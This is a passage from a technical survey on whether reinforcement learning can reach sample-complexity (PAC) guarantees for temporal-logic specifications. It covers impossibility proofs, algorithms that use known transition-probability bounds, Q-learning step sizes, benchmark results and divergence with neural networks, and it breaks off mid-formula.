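With a PAC guarantee, an engineer would know before training how many samples N are enough for a given accuracy ε and failure probability δ. Yang and colleagues prove that such a guarantee exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always determines whether it is satisfied. For every other formula, the learner needs extra information about the environment for such a guarantee.

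### Two environments that look alike

The proof uses the specification F h ("eventually reach h") and two environments, M₁ and M₂, each with three states g, h and q. The agent starts in g and chooses between actions a₁ and a₂. Either action keeps it in g with probability 1 − p and makes it leave g forever with probability p. When the agent leaves g in M₁, it goes to h if it chose a₁ and to q if it chose a₂. In M₂, the two destinations are swapped. An agent that always chooses the action that leads to h reaches h with probability 1, and one that always chooses the other action never reaches it.

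If ε is below 1/2, no policy is within ε of optimal in both M₁ and M₂. At every step in g, the agent leaves with probability p whichever action it takes, so its time in g follows the same distribution in both environments. The action it takes on the step when it leaves g leads to h in exactly one of them. For any policy, including one that randomises or depends on the whole history, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments therefore add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2.

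Now suppose that the learner has drawn N samples and none of them leaves g. Such a record is equally likely in M₁ and M₂, so the learner has no basis for telling them apart. Given such a record, it fails with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two environments. The record itself has probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner can therefore keep its failure probability below δ in both environments only if ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means

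N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, but N may not depend on p because the learner does not know p. Yang and colleagues' definition requires N to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but no function of these quantities, polynomial or not, is large enough for every p.

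Better exploration would not help, because the proof already allows the learner to sample any action in any state, choose each sample based on all earlier ones, and compute without limit. The learner still lacks an observation of the outcome of a rare event in a state it can already reach.

The courier faces the same problem if the learner does not know which route has the hazard. In a second environment, the short route is safe and each long trip passes through the hazard with probability p. "Always long" is optimal in the original environment, and "always short" is optimal in the second. A robot that returns to the dock forever takes at least one of the routes infinitely often, so any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to at most 1. Until the robot first meets the hazard, its experience fits both environments equally well. With p = 0.001, any learner therefore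 needs at least 2,300 trips for a 95 per cent guarantee that covers both environments.

### From one formula to every formula

To extend the bound to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues look for infinite sequences of labels that they call uncommittable. Such a sequence ends in a repeating loop, and switching to one fixed continuation after any number of rounds would change whether the sequence satisfies the formula. For example, the courier's specification accepts an endless alternation between the dock and unlabelled states, but a visit to the hazard after any number of trips would violate it. Conversely, a run that never visits h violates F h, but a visit to h at any time would satisfy it.

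Every formula outside the guarantee class has an accepted uncommittable sequence, and every formula outside the safety class has a rejected one. A formula in both classes is finitary, so every non-finitary formula has at least one uncommittable sequence.

If a formula is outside the guarantee class, its deterministic Rabin automaton must have a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. Otherwise, a run that entered an accepting cycle could never be rejected, so a finite prefix would prove that the run satisfies the formula, and the formula would be in the guarantee class. The labels along the path from the accepting cycle to the rejecting one form the required sequence. The proof for formulas outside the safety class is the same with accepting and rejecting cycles swapped.

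Yang and colleagues build larger versions of M₁ and M₂ in which the states carry these labels. The agent goes round the loop and chooses a₁ or a₂ at the end of each round. With probability 1 − p it starts another round. With probability p it moves to a part of the environment where the run is certain either to satisfy the formula or to violate it, depending on the action and the environment. Satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching h in the small example, so the lower bound on N also applies here.

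For finitary formulas, a PAC guarantee does exist. Let H be the number of steps that settles the formula. The learner tracks the formula with a finite automaton and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts within H steps. Learning to maximise rewards over H steps is a standard problem, and Yang and colleagues use a known algorithm for it whose sample bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

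(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) log(1/δ),

where |S| is the number of product states and |A| the number of actions. The bound contains no transition probability. It can still be very large, because the number of automaton states may grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The formulas themselves can also be long. In plain LTL, "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, so several researchers have designed more compact languages for finitary tasks.

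A learner can ignore sufficiently rare hazards over a fixed horizon and still be near-optimal, but no positive risk is small enough to ignore over an infinite run. Suppose the courier only has to stay out of the hazard for 6,000 steps, long enough for at most 3,000 short trips. A risk of one in a million per trip then lowers the satisfaction probability by at most 0.3 percentage points, so a learner that overlooks it is still within ε = 0.01 of optimal. The risk has to be about 3.3 in a million to lower the probability by 1 percentage point, and a robot that makes 900,000 short trips has a 95 per cent chance of meeting a hazard that frequent at least once.

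### Fifteen algorithms and a varying probability

Yang and colleagues tested whether current algorithms need more samples when p is smaller. They combined five reward schemes, including the sink and the two discount factors, with Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA. They ran the 15 combinations on F h in the three-state environment and on a reachability task in a grid world with traps.

The experiments in the three-state environment used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 values of N between 10 and 100,000. For each pair of values, the algorithm was trained repeatedly to estimate how often the learned policy came within ε = 0.1 of optimal, until the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.01. In the grid world, p was the probability that a move fails and the robot stays where it is, and it ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. N ranged from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 for algorithms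 that needed longer.

With Q-learning and two discount factors, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased, and a smaller p moved the curve to the right. The other combinations and the grid world gave similar results. Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 grew exponentially as p fell. However, their values of p form a geometric progression, so even growth proportional to 1/p, which the lower bound requires, would look exponential from one value to the next.

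The impossibility theorem holds for all algorithms and does not depend on the experiment. The experiment shows that the dependence on p already matters at ordinary probabilities such as 0.01. An engineer who does not know p cannot tell which curve applies, and so cannot determine the success rate from the number of samples drawn.

### Continuity of the objective

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications or the class of reachability specifications. Finding one specification in a class that no algorithm can learn is enough to prove this for the class. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers each formula separately, so it also shows exactly which formulas can be learned. Yang and colleagues note that their proof can be adapted to Alur and colleagues' version of the PAC definition, which counts the bad policies in the whole sequence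 the learner produces.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use continuity to explain which objectives are PAC-learnable. An objective assigns a number to every infinite run, and two runs are close if they share a long initial segment. The objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε of each other. They prove that every such objective is PAC-learnable, because a learner can ignore everything after step H and use an algorithm for that horizon.

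An LTL formula gives each run the value 1 or 0. Two values that differ by less than 1 must be equal, so the formula is uniformly continuous only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine its value.

A discounted return is uniformly continuous even though it depends on the whole run. With γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99 in the two-discount scheme, the steps after roughly the first 46,000 change the return by at most 0.01. Yang and colleagues show that this scheme is PAC-learnable, and so is a variant of LTL whose operators expire after a random time. In that variant, "eventually reach the goal" means reaching it before a random deadline, for example one that arrives with probability 0.1 at each step.

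The guarantee for the two-discount scheme covers only the return, so a policy with a nearly optimal return may still satisfy the specification with probability 0. Average rewards avoid this mismatch, but learning with them has no finite-sample guarantee without further assumptions about the environment, because a few early steps do not determine a long-run average.

### Convergence without a deadline

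These results are consistent with the convergence theorems. A simple learner for M₁ and M₂ tries actions in g and outputs a random guess until it first sees the agent leave. From then on, it outputs the right action. For every positive p, the agent leaves after finitely many samples with probability 1, so the learner converges. The table shows the probability that its policy is wrong after N samples, which is ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

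| Samples N | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.452 | 0.4995 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.184 | 0.495 |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.00002 | 0.452 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.184 |

Each column tends to 0 as N grows, as asymptotic convergence requires. A PAC guarantee would need a single row whose entries are below δ for every possible p. No such row exists, because the entries in any row approach 0.5 as p gets smaller.

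Letting the learner decide from its data when to stop cannot provide the guarantee either. A learner designed only for M₁ and M₂ could wait for the first exit, which takes 1/p samples on average, but a general learner must also stop in an environment where nothing ever leaves g. Suppose that it stops there within T samples with probability 0.99. If p is small enough, T samples in M₁ or M₂ will also contain no exit with probability 0.99. The learner then stops without having seen an exit with probability at least 0.98, and in one of the two environments it is wrong in at least half of those cases.

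### What extra knowledge buys

The impossibility proof needs p to be arbitrarily small. A known lower bound on p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability, rules this out. Yang and colleagues point to a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a PAC guarantee once the user supplies p_min. Palasamudram and colleagues build on a 2019 algorithm for reaching a target, by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger.

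The later method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state. The learner estimates the probability of each observed transition by subtracting a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ_P)/(2n)) from its observed frequency, where n is the number of tries and δ_P the permitted error probability. These cautious estimates add up to less than 1. For the lower bound, the learner assumes that the missing probability leads to failure, and for the upper bound, that it leads to the target. Once the two bounds at the initial state are within ε of each other, the policy used to compute the lower bound is nearly optimal.

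End components can prevent the upper and lower bounds from converging. If a robot can circle between two states, each may keep an upper bound of 1 only because the other has it. The learner therefore merges each end component into a single state, using p_min to calculate how many tries it needs before treating a set of states as closed.

After the courier has made 10,000 short trips and met ten hazards, the hazard's observed frequency is 0.001, but the safety margin for δ_P = 0.05 is 0.0136, so the cautious estimate of the hazard's probability is 0. A single hazard still proves that the transition exists. That is enough for the courier because, as Palasamudram and colleagues note, the states from which some policy satisfies a specification with probability 1 depend only on which transitions are possible. A learner that knows p_min = 0.001 can try each of the nine state-action pairs in the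 courier's environment about 12,100 times. It then knows every possible transition with 95 per cent confidence and can work out that "always long" is exactly optimal.

In general, p_min limits how long a run is likely to stay undecided. After the merging, some sequence of at most |S| transitions ends the run, whatever the policy does, so each block of |S| steps ends it with probability at least p_min^|S|. After |S| ln(1/ε)/p_min^|S| steps, the probability that the run is still undecided is at most ε. With ten states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 460 billion steps.

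Other methods take a time directly as input. Fu and Topcu (2014) use the time until the process reaches a steady state. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi's PAC algorithm for LTL uses a recurrence time, which measures how quickly runs settle into their long-run behaviour.

For reachability, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) use the expected conditional distance L, which is the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. At most a fraction ε/2 of those runs can take more than 2L/ε steps. A horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε steps therefore reduces the best achievable probability of reaching the target by at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for the learner's estimation errors. For L = 50 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 10,200 steps, regardless of the number of states.

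In M₁ and M₂, L is 1/p, so a user who declares L effectively declares p. For the courier with the sink scheme and ζ = 0.99, L is about 600, which gives a horizon of about 24,000 steps for ε = 0.05. The guarantee covers the probability of reaching the sink, and a policy that nearly maximises this probability may never entirely stop taking the short route.

Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can also run with a fixed time limit, in which case it returns a policy and the smallest ε it can certify. This ε may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

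### When the declared value is wrong

Suppose an engineer declares that p_min is 0.01, although the courier's true p is 0.001. If the hazard had a probability of at least 0.01, the robot's chance of making 299 short trips without meeting it would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just below 0.05. After 299 clean trips, the learner therefore rules out the hazard with 95 per cent confidence. At the true p, the chance of 299 clean trips is 0.999²⁹⁹, or about 74 per cent.

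In those cases the learner assigns both routes a satisfaction probability of 1, and it may return "always short". That policy is certified with 95 per cent confidence, but its true satisfaction probability is 0. The engineer cannot detect the error from the record, because 299 clean trips look the same whether or not the alley is safe. The robot has not met a hazard, which is the only thing that could make the engineer doubt the declared value.

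Declaring too low a value is safe, but the number of clean trips needed to rule out the hazard grows in inverse proportion to p_min. At the same confidence, the learner needs about 3,000 clean trips with p_min = 0.001 and about 30,000 with p_min = 0.0001.

### Regret

A regret bound limits the total loss during learning. The regret after K episodes is the sum of J* − J(π) over those episodes, where π is the policy the learner used in each one. An algorithm is regret-free if its average regret per episode tends to 0. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) developed a regret-free algorithm for LTL specifications.

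Palasamudram and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose average regret falls to 0 may still produce infinitely many policies that are not optimal. Suppose the courier's learner outputs the wrong policy, "always short", in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), and "always long" in all the others. After a million episodes it has used the wrong policy 1,000 times, an average regret of 0.001, and the average continues to fall towards 0. But the policies do not converge, and an engineer who stops after exactly one million episodes, which is a perfect square, gets "always short".

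Palasamudram and colleagues therefore call regret-free guarantees much weaker than asymptotic ones. This is right in the limit, since average regret tends to 0 whenever the policies converge, but can also do so when they don't. However, a regret bound with known constants also covers finite training, which a convergence theorem does not. If the engineer picks one of the first K policies at random, its expected loss is the average regret, 0.001 in the example. With episodes of limited length, such a bound would amount to a PAC guarantee. The impossibility theorem then implies that its constants must depend on something unknown about the environment, unless the specification is finitary.

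### Guessing in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues turn PAC learning with a declared p_min into an algorithm that needs no declaration. Their algorithm runs in stages k = 1, 2, 3, … and sets three quantities to 1/2ᵏ in stage k: its guess p_k at p_min, the accuracy ε_k and the permitted failure probability δ_k. In each stage, it does the following:

- It simulates the environment N_k times and adds the transitions to its counts from earlier stages.
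- It merges the end components it has found and computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each state.
- It outputs a deterministic memoryless policy π_k that is optimal in the estimated model.

The convergence proof shows that once p_k has fallen to p_min or below, a large enough N_k ensures that the policy π_k is within ε_k of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ_k. The failure probability δ_k covers inaccurate transition probabilities, wrongly identified end components and too few visits to some transition.

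The next step uses the gap ε_diff between the best and next-best values among the finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Once ε_k is smaller than ε_diff, any of these policies within ε_k of optimal is exactly optimal.

The failure probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, as in the method of Le and colleagues. After the last failure, every stage outputs an optimal policy. If both conditions hold from stage 10 onwards, for instance, the probability that any of those stages fails is at most 1/512.

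This guarantee differs little from asymptotic convergence, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as stronger because the policies become exactly optimal instead of only approaching the optimal value. Any learner that outputs only deterministic memoryless policies has a finite set of possible policy values, so those values can converge to the optimal value only by eventually equaling it. The more useful result is that the decisive stage depends on just two properties of the environment, p_min and ε_diff.

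They also prove a lower bound on ε_diff for environments whose transition probabilities are fractions. The values of a policy solve a system of linear equations. Multiplying each equation by a common denominator of its probabilities makes all the coefficients integers. By Cramer's rule, each value is then a ratio of two integer determinants, and the size of the system limits the denominator. Two different fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′), which leads to

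ε_diff ≥ (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator needed for any state-action pair.

With three states, two actions and D = 10, the bound is 20⁻¹² · 2⁻⁶, or about 2^(−57.9), so the theory guarantees optimal policies only from stage 58 onwards. Nonzero probabilities in tenths are at least 0.1, and the guess at p_min is already down to 0.0625 at stage 4, so the delay comes entirely from the gap. At stage 58, the required accuracy is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the sample bound in the proof, which grows with 1/ε_k², exceeds 10³⁴ tries for each transition.

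The true gap is usually much larger than the bound. For the courier with the sink scheme and ζ = 0.99, the two routes reach the sink with probabilities 1 and 0.910. This gap of 0.09 is large enough from stage 4, and the guess at p_min is low enough from stage 10, so both conditions hold from stage 10. With 17 states, two actions and D = 1,000, the general bound gives stage 780. Even reaching stage 10 would take too many simulations with the N_k that the proof prescribes, so Palasamudram and colleagues use far fewer in their experiments.

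An engineer who knew p and the gap could calculate that stage 10 is enough, but the learner has neither value. If p were one in a billion, the guess would not be low enough until stage 30, and p could be that small even if the robot has met no hazard by stage 10.

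## How long convergence takes and whether a run reveals it

When the goal is a high satisfaction probability, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. For a discounted return, by contrast, researchers have worked out how many samples Q-learning needs. The number depends heavily on the step sizes and on the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which later rewards still count. The courier needs a γ above 0.99975, so its effective horizon is more than 4,000 steps.

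### Step sizes and the effective horizon

The step size affects convergence time even without randomness. Suppose a state has a single action, which gives no reward and returns to the same state. The state's true value is 0, but its table entry starts at 1. Each target is γ times the current entry, so an update with step size α multiplies the entry by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 1/n at the n-th visit, the entry after n updates is close to n^(−1/H), where H = 1/(1 − γ). It falls to one half only after about 2^H updates, which is about 10¹²⁰⁴ for H = 4,000.

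*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that this exponential dependence on H is inherent in step sizes of 1/n, and that the convergence time is polynomial in H with step sizes of 1/n^ω, where ω lies between 1/2 and 1. In the example, ω = 0.8 halves the entry after about 5 × 10¹³ updates. With a rescaled step size of 1/(1 + n/H), the entry after n updates is exactly 1/(1 + n/H), so it halves after 4,000 updates and falls to 1 per cent after 396,000. All three schedules meet the step-size condition of the convergence theorem, so the theorem guarantees convergence whether halving the entry takes 4,000 updates or 10¹²⁰⁴.

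With random transitions, the learner must also average out noise. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compares the known bounds when the learner draws one sample for every state-action pair in each round. The bounds give the number of samples after which all entries are likely to be within ε of their true values. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values can be as high as H, so an error of 1 is small by comparison. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

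| Step size at the n-th visit | Source of the bound | Samples per state-action pair | For H = 4,000 and ε close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | Even-Dar and Mansour | 2^H · H⁴/ε² | 10¹²¹⁸ |
| 1/n^0.8 | Even-Dar and Mansour | H⁵/ε^2.5 | 10¹⁸ |
| 1/(1 + n/H) | Wainwright (2019) | H⁵/ε² | 10¹⁸ |
| 1/(1 + n/H) | Li and colleagues | H⁴/ε² | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| none (model-based methods) | earlier work | H³/ε² | 6 × 10¹⁰ |

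*Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) derives the third bound from a general theorem on noisy updates that preserve an ordering. Li and colleagues improved the bound by a factor of H. They also showed that no further improvement is possible for ordinary Q-learning, by constructing an MDP with four states and two actions on which the algorithm needs at least about H⁴/ε² rounds.

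Model-based methods, which estimate the transition probabilities and then compute a policy, need only H³/ε² samples per state-action pair, and no method can do better in general. Q-learning needs an extra factor of H because its target takes a maximum over actions. If two actions are equally good and both estimates are noisy, the larger estimate is too high on average, and the update carries this error to earlier states. Li and colleagues proved that H³/ε² samples per state are enough when each state has only one action, since there is no maximum to take.

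### Three learners for the courier

These bounds apply to the simplest reward for the courier, a reward of 1 at the dock in mode "ok" with a single discount factor. At γ = 0.99975 the two routes have practically the same return, so a learner needs a somewhat higher γ to tell them apart. At γ = 0.9999, H is 10,000 and the true entries at the dock are about 1,667 for "long" and 1,666 for "short", so an error below 0.5 in every entry ensures the right choice. For an error of 0.5, the bound of Li and colleagues is about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples for each state-action pair.

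That is a worst-case figure, and the courier is an easy case with one random transition and one decision. How many trips it needs still depends on how the learner uses its data:

- A learner that stores its transitions and solves the resulting model matches the observed frequencies, so the earlier figure of about 10,000 short trips for a 1 per cent risk of the wrong route applies to it.
- With step size 1/(1 + n/H), an entry is roughly an average over the last 2n/H targets, because later updates wash out the older ones. That window covers 10,000 short trips only after about 50 million.
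- With step size 1/n and a table that starts at 0, the entries after a million visits to each pair are only about 7 for "short" and 5 for "long". "Short" leads because rewards at the dock reach its entry through one intermediate entry instead of five, and each intermediate entry still averages in its old targets, which were too low. Apart from noise, the order reverses only after more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ visits.

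The convergence theorem covers the last learner, but for as long as anyone could run that learner, it would recommend a policy with satisfaction probability 0.

### Nine benchmark models

Two papers from 2026 tested learning algorithms that have convergence proofs on the same nine models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection for probabilistic model checkers. The nine include models of network protocols and mutual-exclusion algorithms, and they have between 7 and 27,766 states. The task in each is to reach a target.

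Chang and Bansal compared their online version of undiscounted Q-learning, the version that replays each episode in reverse, and the staged, model-based algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, run with its published code and settings. Both Q-learning versions used a step size of 1/N at the N-th visit and completely random exploration. Each learner had five runs per model and 36 hours per run. The error is the absolute difference between the estimated and the true optimal value at the initial state. For the staged learner, which computes a lower and an upper bound, the estimate is the midpoint of the two.

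The table gives median final errors from these runs. "Depth" is the smallest number of steps from the initial state to the target. The last column comes from separate experiments by Palasamudram and colleagues and gives the number of samples after which the staged learner's policy had converged.

| Model | Depth | Optimal value | Error, reverse order | Error, online | Error, staged | Samples until the staged policy converged |
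|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 2 | 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00013 | 0.0069 | 55 |
| philosophers.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.000015 | 0.020 | 35,000 |
| rabin.3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.000017 | 0.0072 | 450,000 |
| pacman | 7 | 0.551 | 0.00001 | 0.00016 | 0.062 | 10 million |
| ij.10 | 9 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.55 | 0.11 | 820,000 |
| consensus.2 | 12 | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.79 | 0.039 | 400,000 |
| zeroconf | 17 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.065 | 12,000 |
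| csma | 47 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.041 | 570 million |
| firewire | 76 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 3.4 million |

On firewire, the online learner still had an error of 1.0 after 2.8 × 10⁸ samples, although every episode reached the target. The reverse-order learner had an error of 0 within 215 samples. Chang and Bansal attribute the difference to the target's depth. With step size 1/N, each entry is the average of all its update targets so far, including the zeros from before any positive value reached it, and the delay grows exponentially with depth.

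The delay is severe even on a plain line of 76 states. The last entry before the target becomes 1 in the first episode. The one before it is 0 after the first episode, 1/2 after the second and 2/3 after the third, and each entry further back lags behind the one after it. The entry at the start reaches 1/2 only after more than 10³² episodes, while a run of 2.8 × 10⁸ samples contains fewer than four million such episodes. If the updates are made in reverse order, a single episode sets every entry to 1, because the first update of each entry has step size 1 and copies a value that is already 1.

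The reverse-order results on the six models with optimal value 1 are weaker evidence for the method than its results on csma and pacman. Chang and Bansal attribute the six results to a theorem for models in which every terminal state the agent can reach is a target. If such a model has no end components among its non-terminal states, every policy reaches a target with certainty, so every policy is optimal before any training. If the theorem is the right explanation, these runs measure how fast a value travels back along a path, and are little evidence of how fast the learner finds a good policy. One successful episode would set every value along its path to 1 even if the true value were 0.5. On csma, where the value is 0.5, the reverse-order learner needed about 10⁷ samples to keep its error below 0.01, and on pacman it needed about 10⁴.

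The staged learner kept its error below 0.01 on only two of the nine models, ij.3 and rabin.3, after 2.8 × 10⁷ and 9.3 × 10⁸ samples. Yet Palasamudram and colleagues, who ran ten trials per model with the same time limit, found that the policy converged at a median stage of 2. On firewire, the policy converged after 3.4 million samples, although the midpoint of the bounds was still off by 0.12 when Chang and Bansal's runs ended. The two papers measured different things, and a policy can be optimal long before the learner can estimate its value accurately. On rabin.3, the staged learner had an optimal policy after seeing 3.9 per cent of the states.

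The theory of the staged learner does not explain this early success. At stage 2 the learner's guess at p_min is 1/4, which is too high for most models. Palasamudram and colleagues also ran far fewer simulations than the proof requires, so the theorem does not guarantee the good policies in their experiments. They increased the number of simulations with the square of the stage and in proportion to the number of states found.

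### Stopping rules

A user who does not know the true values must decide when to stop from the run alone. With a step size of 1/N, the updates become small even if the error is still large. After a million visits, the courier's entry for "short" rises by about half a millionth per visit, but it is still about 1,659 below its true value. On the line of 76 states, every update after the millionth episode is smaller than 10⁻⁶. A rule that stops when updates fall below that size would return an estimate of practically 0 for a state whose value is 1.

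Watching the greedy policy does not show whether the learner has converged either. The courier's 1/N learner would typically prefer the short route from the beginning and never change, which looks the same as convergence. Its returns would also look good, since short trips bring frequent rewards until the robot meets the hazard. Shao and Kwiatkowska criticise earlier work on LTL for judging its settings only by value functions or expected rewards. They used the model checker PRISM to compute the satisfaction probability of their learned policies directly. PRISM needs the transition probabilities, so a researcher can use this check to tell when a learner has converged on a test model, but an engineer whose environment is unknown cannot.

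The sample counts that Chang and Bansal report depend on the true values. They are a fair way to compare algorithms, but a user without those values could not have known to stop at those points. On firewire, nothing in the first 215 samples distinguishes a correct estimate of 1 from one produced by a lucky first episode.

In practice, the staged learner stops when the gap between its bounds no longer shrinks by more than a chosen threshold from one stage to the next. This rule can stop learning too early if the gap plateaus. On the dining philosophers model, the policy was good from stage 2, but the bounds began to close only around stage 16. Palasamudram and colleagues also set a minimum number of stages because in some experiments the bounds improved only after a certain number of samples. The user has to choose that minimum without knowing how long the plateau will last.

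### Rare events and relative error

The zeroconf model has an optimal value of 0.00002, and both of Chang and Bansal's learners ended with an error of 0.00002. Their tables start at 0 for all non-terminal states, so the error was already this small before training, and the reported number of samples needed to get below 0.01 is 1. Palasamudram and colleagues report convergence at stage 1 for the same model, with the optimal value and the policy value both 0.00, but any policy's value would round to 0.00 on this model.

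Relative error, the absolute error divided by the true value, reveals the problem because an estimate of 0 has a relative error of 100 per cent however small the true value is. But a relative criterion is much harder to meet. If each episode under the best policy reached the target with probability 0.00002, the learner would need about 150,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it once. To estimate the probability to within 10 per cent with the same confidence, it would need about 19 million. Random exploration may reach the target even less often.

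Whether this precision matters depends on how often the event can recur. If there is only one attempt, and it succeeds with probability 0.00002 at best, a user may not care which policy the learner picks. But the courier faces its risk on every trip. If the learner estimates the hazard's probability as 0 when it is 0.001, the estimate is well within an absolute error of 0.01, but the resulting policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.

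### Bounds that hold while learning

Lower and upper bounds on the optimal value let a user judge a run without knowing that value. On firewire, where the optimal value is 1, the staged learner's midpoint error of 0.12 corresponds to a lower bound of about 0.76. On zeroconf, its midpoint error of 0.065 corresponds to an upper bound of about 0.13. That is the largest absolute error on zeroconf, but no other result on that model includes a measure of the learner's uncertainty.

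The bounds are wide partly because the safety margin for each transition does not shrink when the transition is rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a transition has a probability of at most 0.00002, the learner would need about 4.6 billion tries, even if it never saw the transition. A bound based on the exact probability of never seeing the transition would require only about 150,000 tries.

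Running fewer simulations than the theory requires only widens the staged learner's bounds, but a guess at p_min that is too high can make them wrong, as can a wrongly declared value. With the stage 2 guess of 1/4 and a permitted error of 5 per cent, the learner treats a set of states as closed after trying each action only 11 times without an exit. It may then set the upper bound to 0 even though a rare exit leads to the target.

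A user who wants to stop as soon as the bounds are close enough also has to account for checking them repeatedly. If the bounds fail with probability 5 per cent at each stage, the chance that they fail at some stage can be much higher. Allowing a failure probability of δ/2ᵏ at stage k keeps the total over all stages to at most δ. With that schedule and a valid lower bound on p_min, the user can stop at any stage and rely on the bounds with confidence 1 − δ.

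This assurance takes many more samples than learning the policy. On the dining philosophers model, if the number of simulations in each stage grows with the square of the stage number, reaching stage 16 takes about 300 times as many simulations as reaching stage 2, even when the learner finds no new states in between.

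## Neural networks, continuous states and imperfect observation

The learners described so far keep a separate record for every state and action, which for the courier means 18 table entries. A robot that steers by camera may never see the same image twice, so it has to compute its estimates with a neural network, a function whose adjustable weights are shared across all states. The convergence theorem for Q-learning also assumes that the labels are correct and that the samples come from the environment where the robot will work. Practical systems usually violate at least one of these conditions.

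### Shared weights and the contraction argument

Updating a table changes one entry, whereas updating a network changes shared weights and so also alters the estimates for states the update was not meant to correct. The Bellman operator still produces targets whose largest error is at most γ times that of the current estimates. But a network usually can't match all its targets at once. Training fits them well on average, and the largest error afterwards can exceed the largest error before the update.

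An example that goes back to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy (1996) has only two states and one weight, w. State x leads to state y, y leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The learner estimates the value of x as w and the value of y as 2w.

Let γ be 0.99 and let w start at 1, so the estimates are 1 and 2. Both targets are 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. A table would store 1.98 twice, and the largest error would fall from 2 to 1.98. With one weight, the learner picks the w′ that minimises (w′ − 1.98)² + (2w′ − 1.98)², which is 1.188. The new estimates are 1.188 and 2.376, so the largest error rises from 2 to 2.376. Every round multiplies w by 1.188, and after 100 rounds it is about 30 million. For any γ above 5/6, w grows without bound, even though the example has no sampling noise and w = 0 would represent the true values exactly.

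The fit gives x and y equal weight, although a run spends all but its first step in y. If the learner weighted the states by how often a run visits them, y would get most of the weight, and w would shrink by about 1 per cent per round. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that this kind of weighting makes the estimates converge when the learner evaluates one fixed policy and the estimates are linear in the learned weights. This guarantee does not cover Q-learning, because it learns about the greedy policy from data that a different policy collected.

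Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, train networks on the product of an environment and an automaton. They describe directly updating the network that estimates returns as "prone to divergence", and compute the update targets from a slowly updated copy of that network. They also use a separate network for each automaton state. A single network that received the automaton state as an input performed poorly because it treated some product states as similar without any basis in the automaton. These measures make training more stable but have no convergence proof.

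### "Any algorithm that maximises the return"

Papers on temporal-logic rewards often leave the choice of RL algorithm to the reader. Kazemi and Soudjani write in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that any off-the-shelf algorithm for continuous systems can learn the policy. Sadigh and colleagues' theorem applies to any algorithm that maximises the discounted return.

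Such statements are conditional. If a policy maximises the return, it also maximises the satisfaction probability, but the proofs do not show that a given algorithm finds such a policy. The convergence theorem for Q-learning proves this for finite tables, but no theorem proves it for the deep networks in these papers. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that convergence guarantees for neural methods are "not well developed", and they do not try to quantify how far the learned policies are from optimal.

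Coming close to the maximum is not enough either. With γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, the courier's two true values at the dock differ so little that a network accurate to within 0.001 everywhere can still rank "short" first.

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give a bound for a policy that does maximise the return. They consider a scheme that discounts only the visits to accepting states, not the steps in between. For a single formula, the policy's satisfaction probability is then below the optimum by at most

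2 ln(1/γ) · O,

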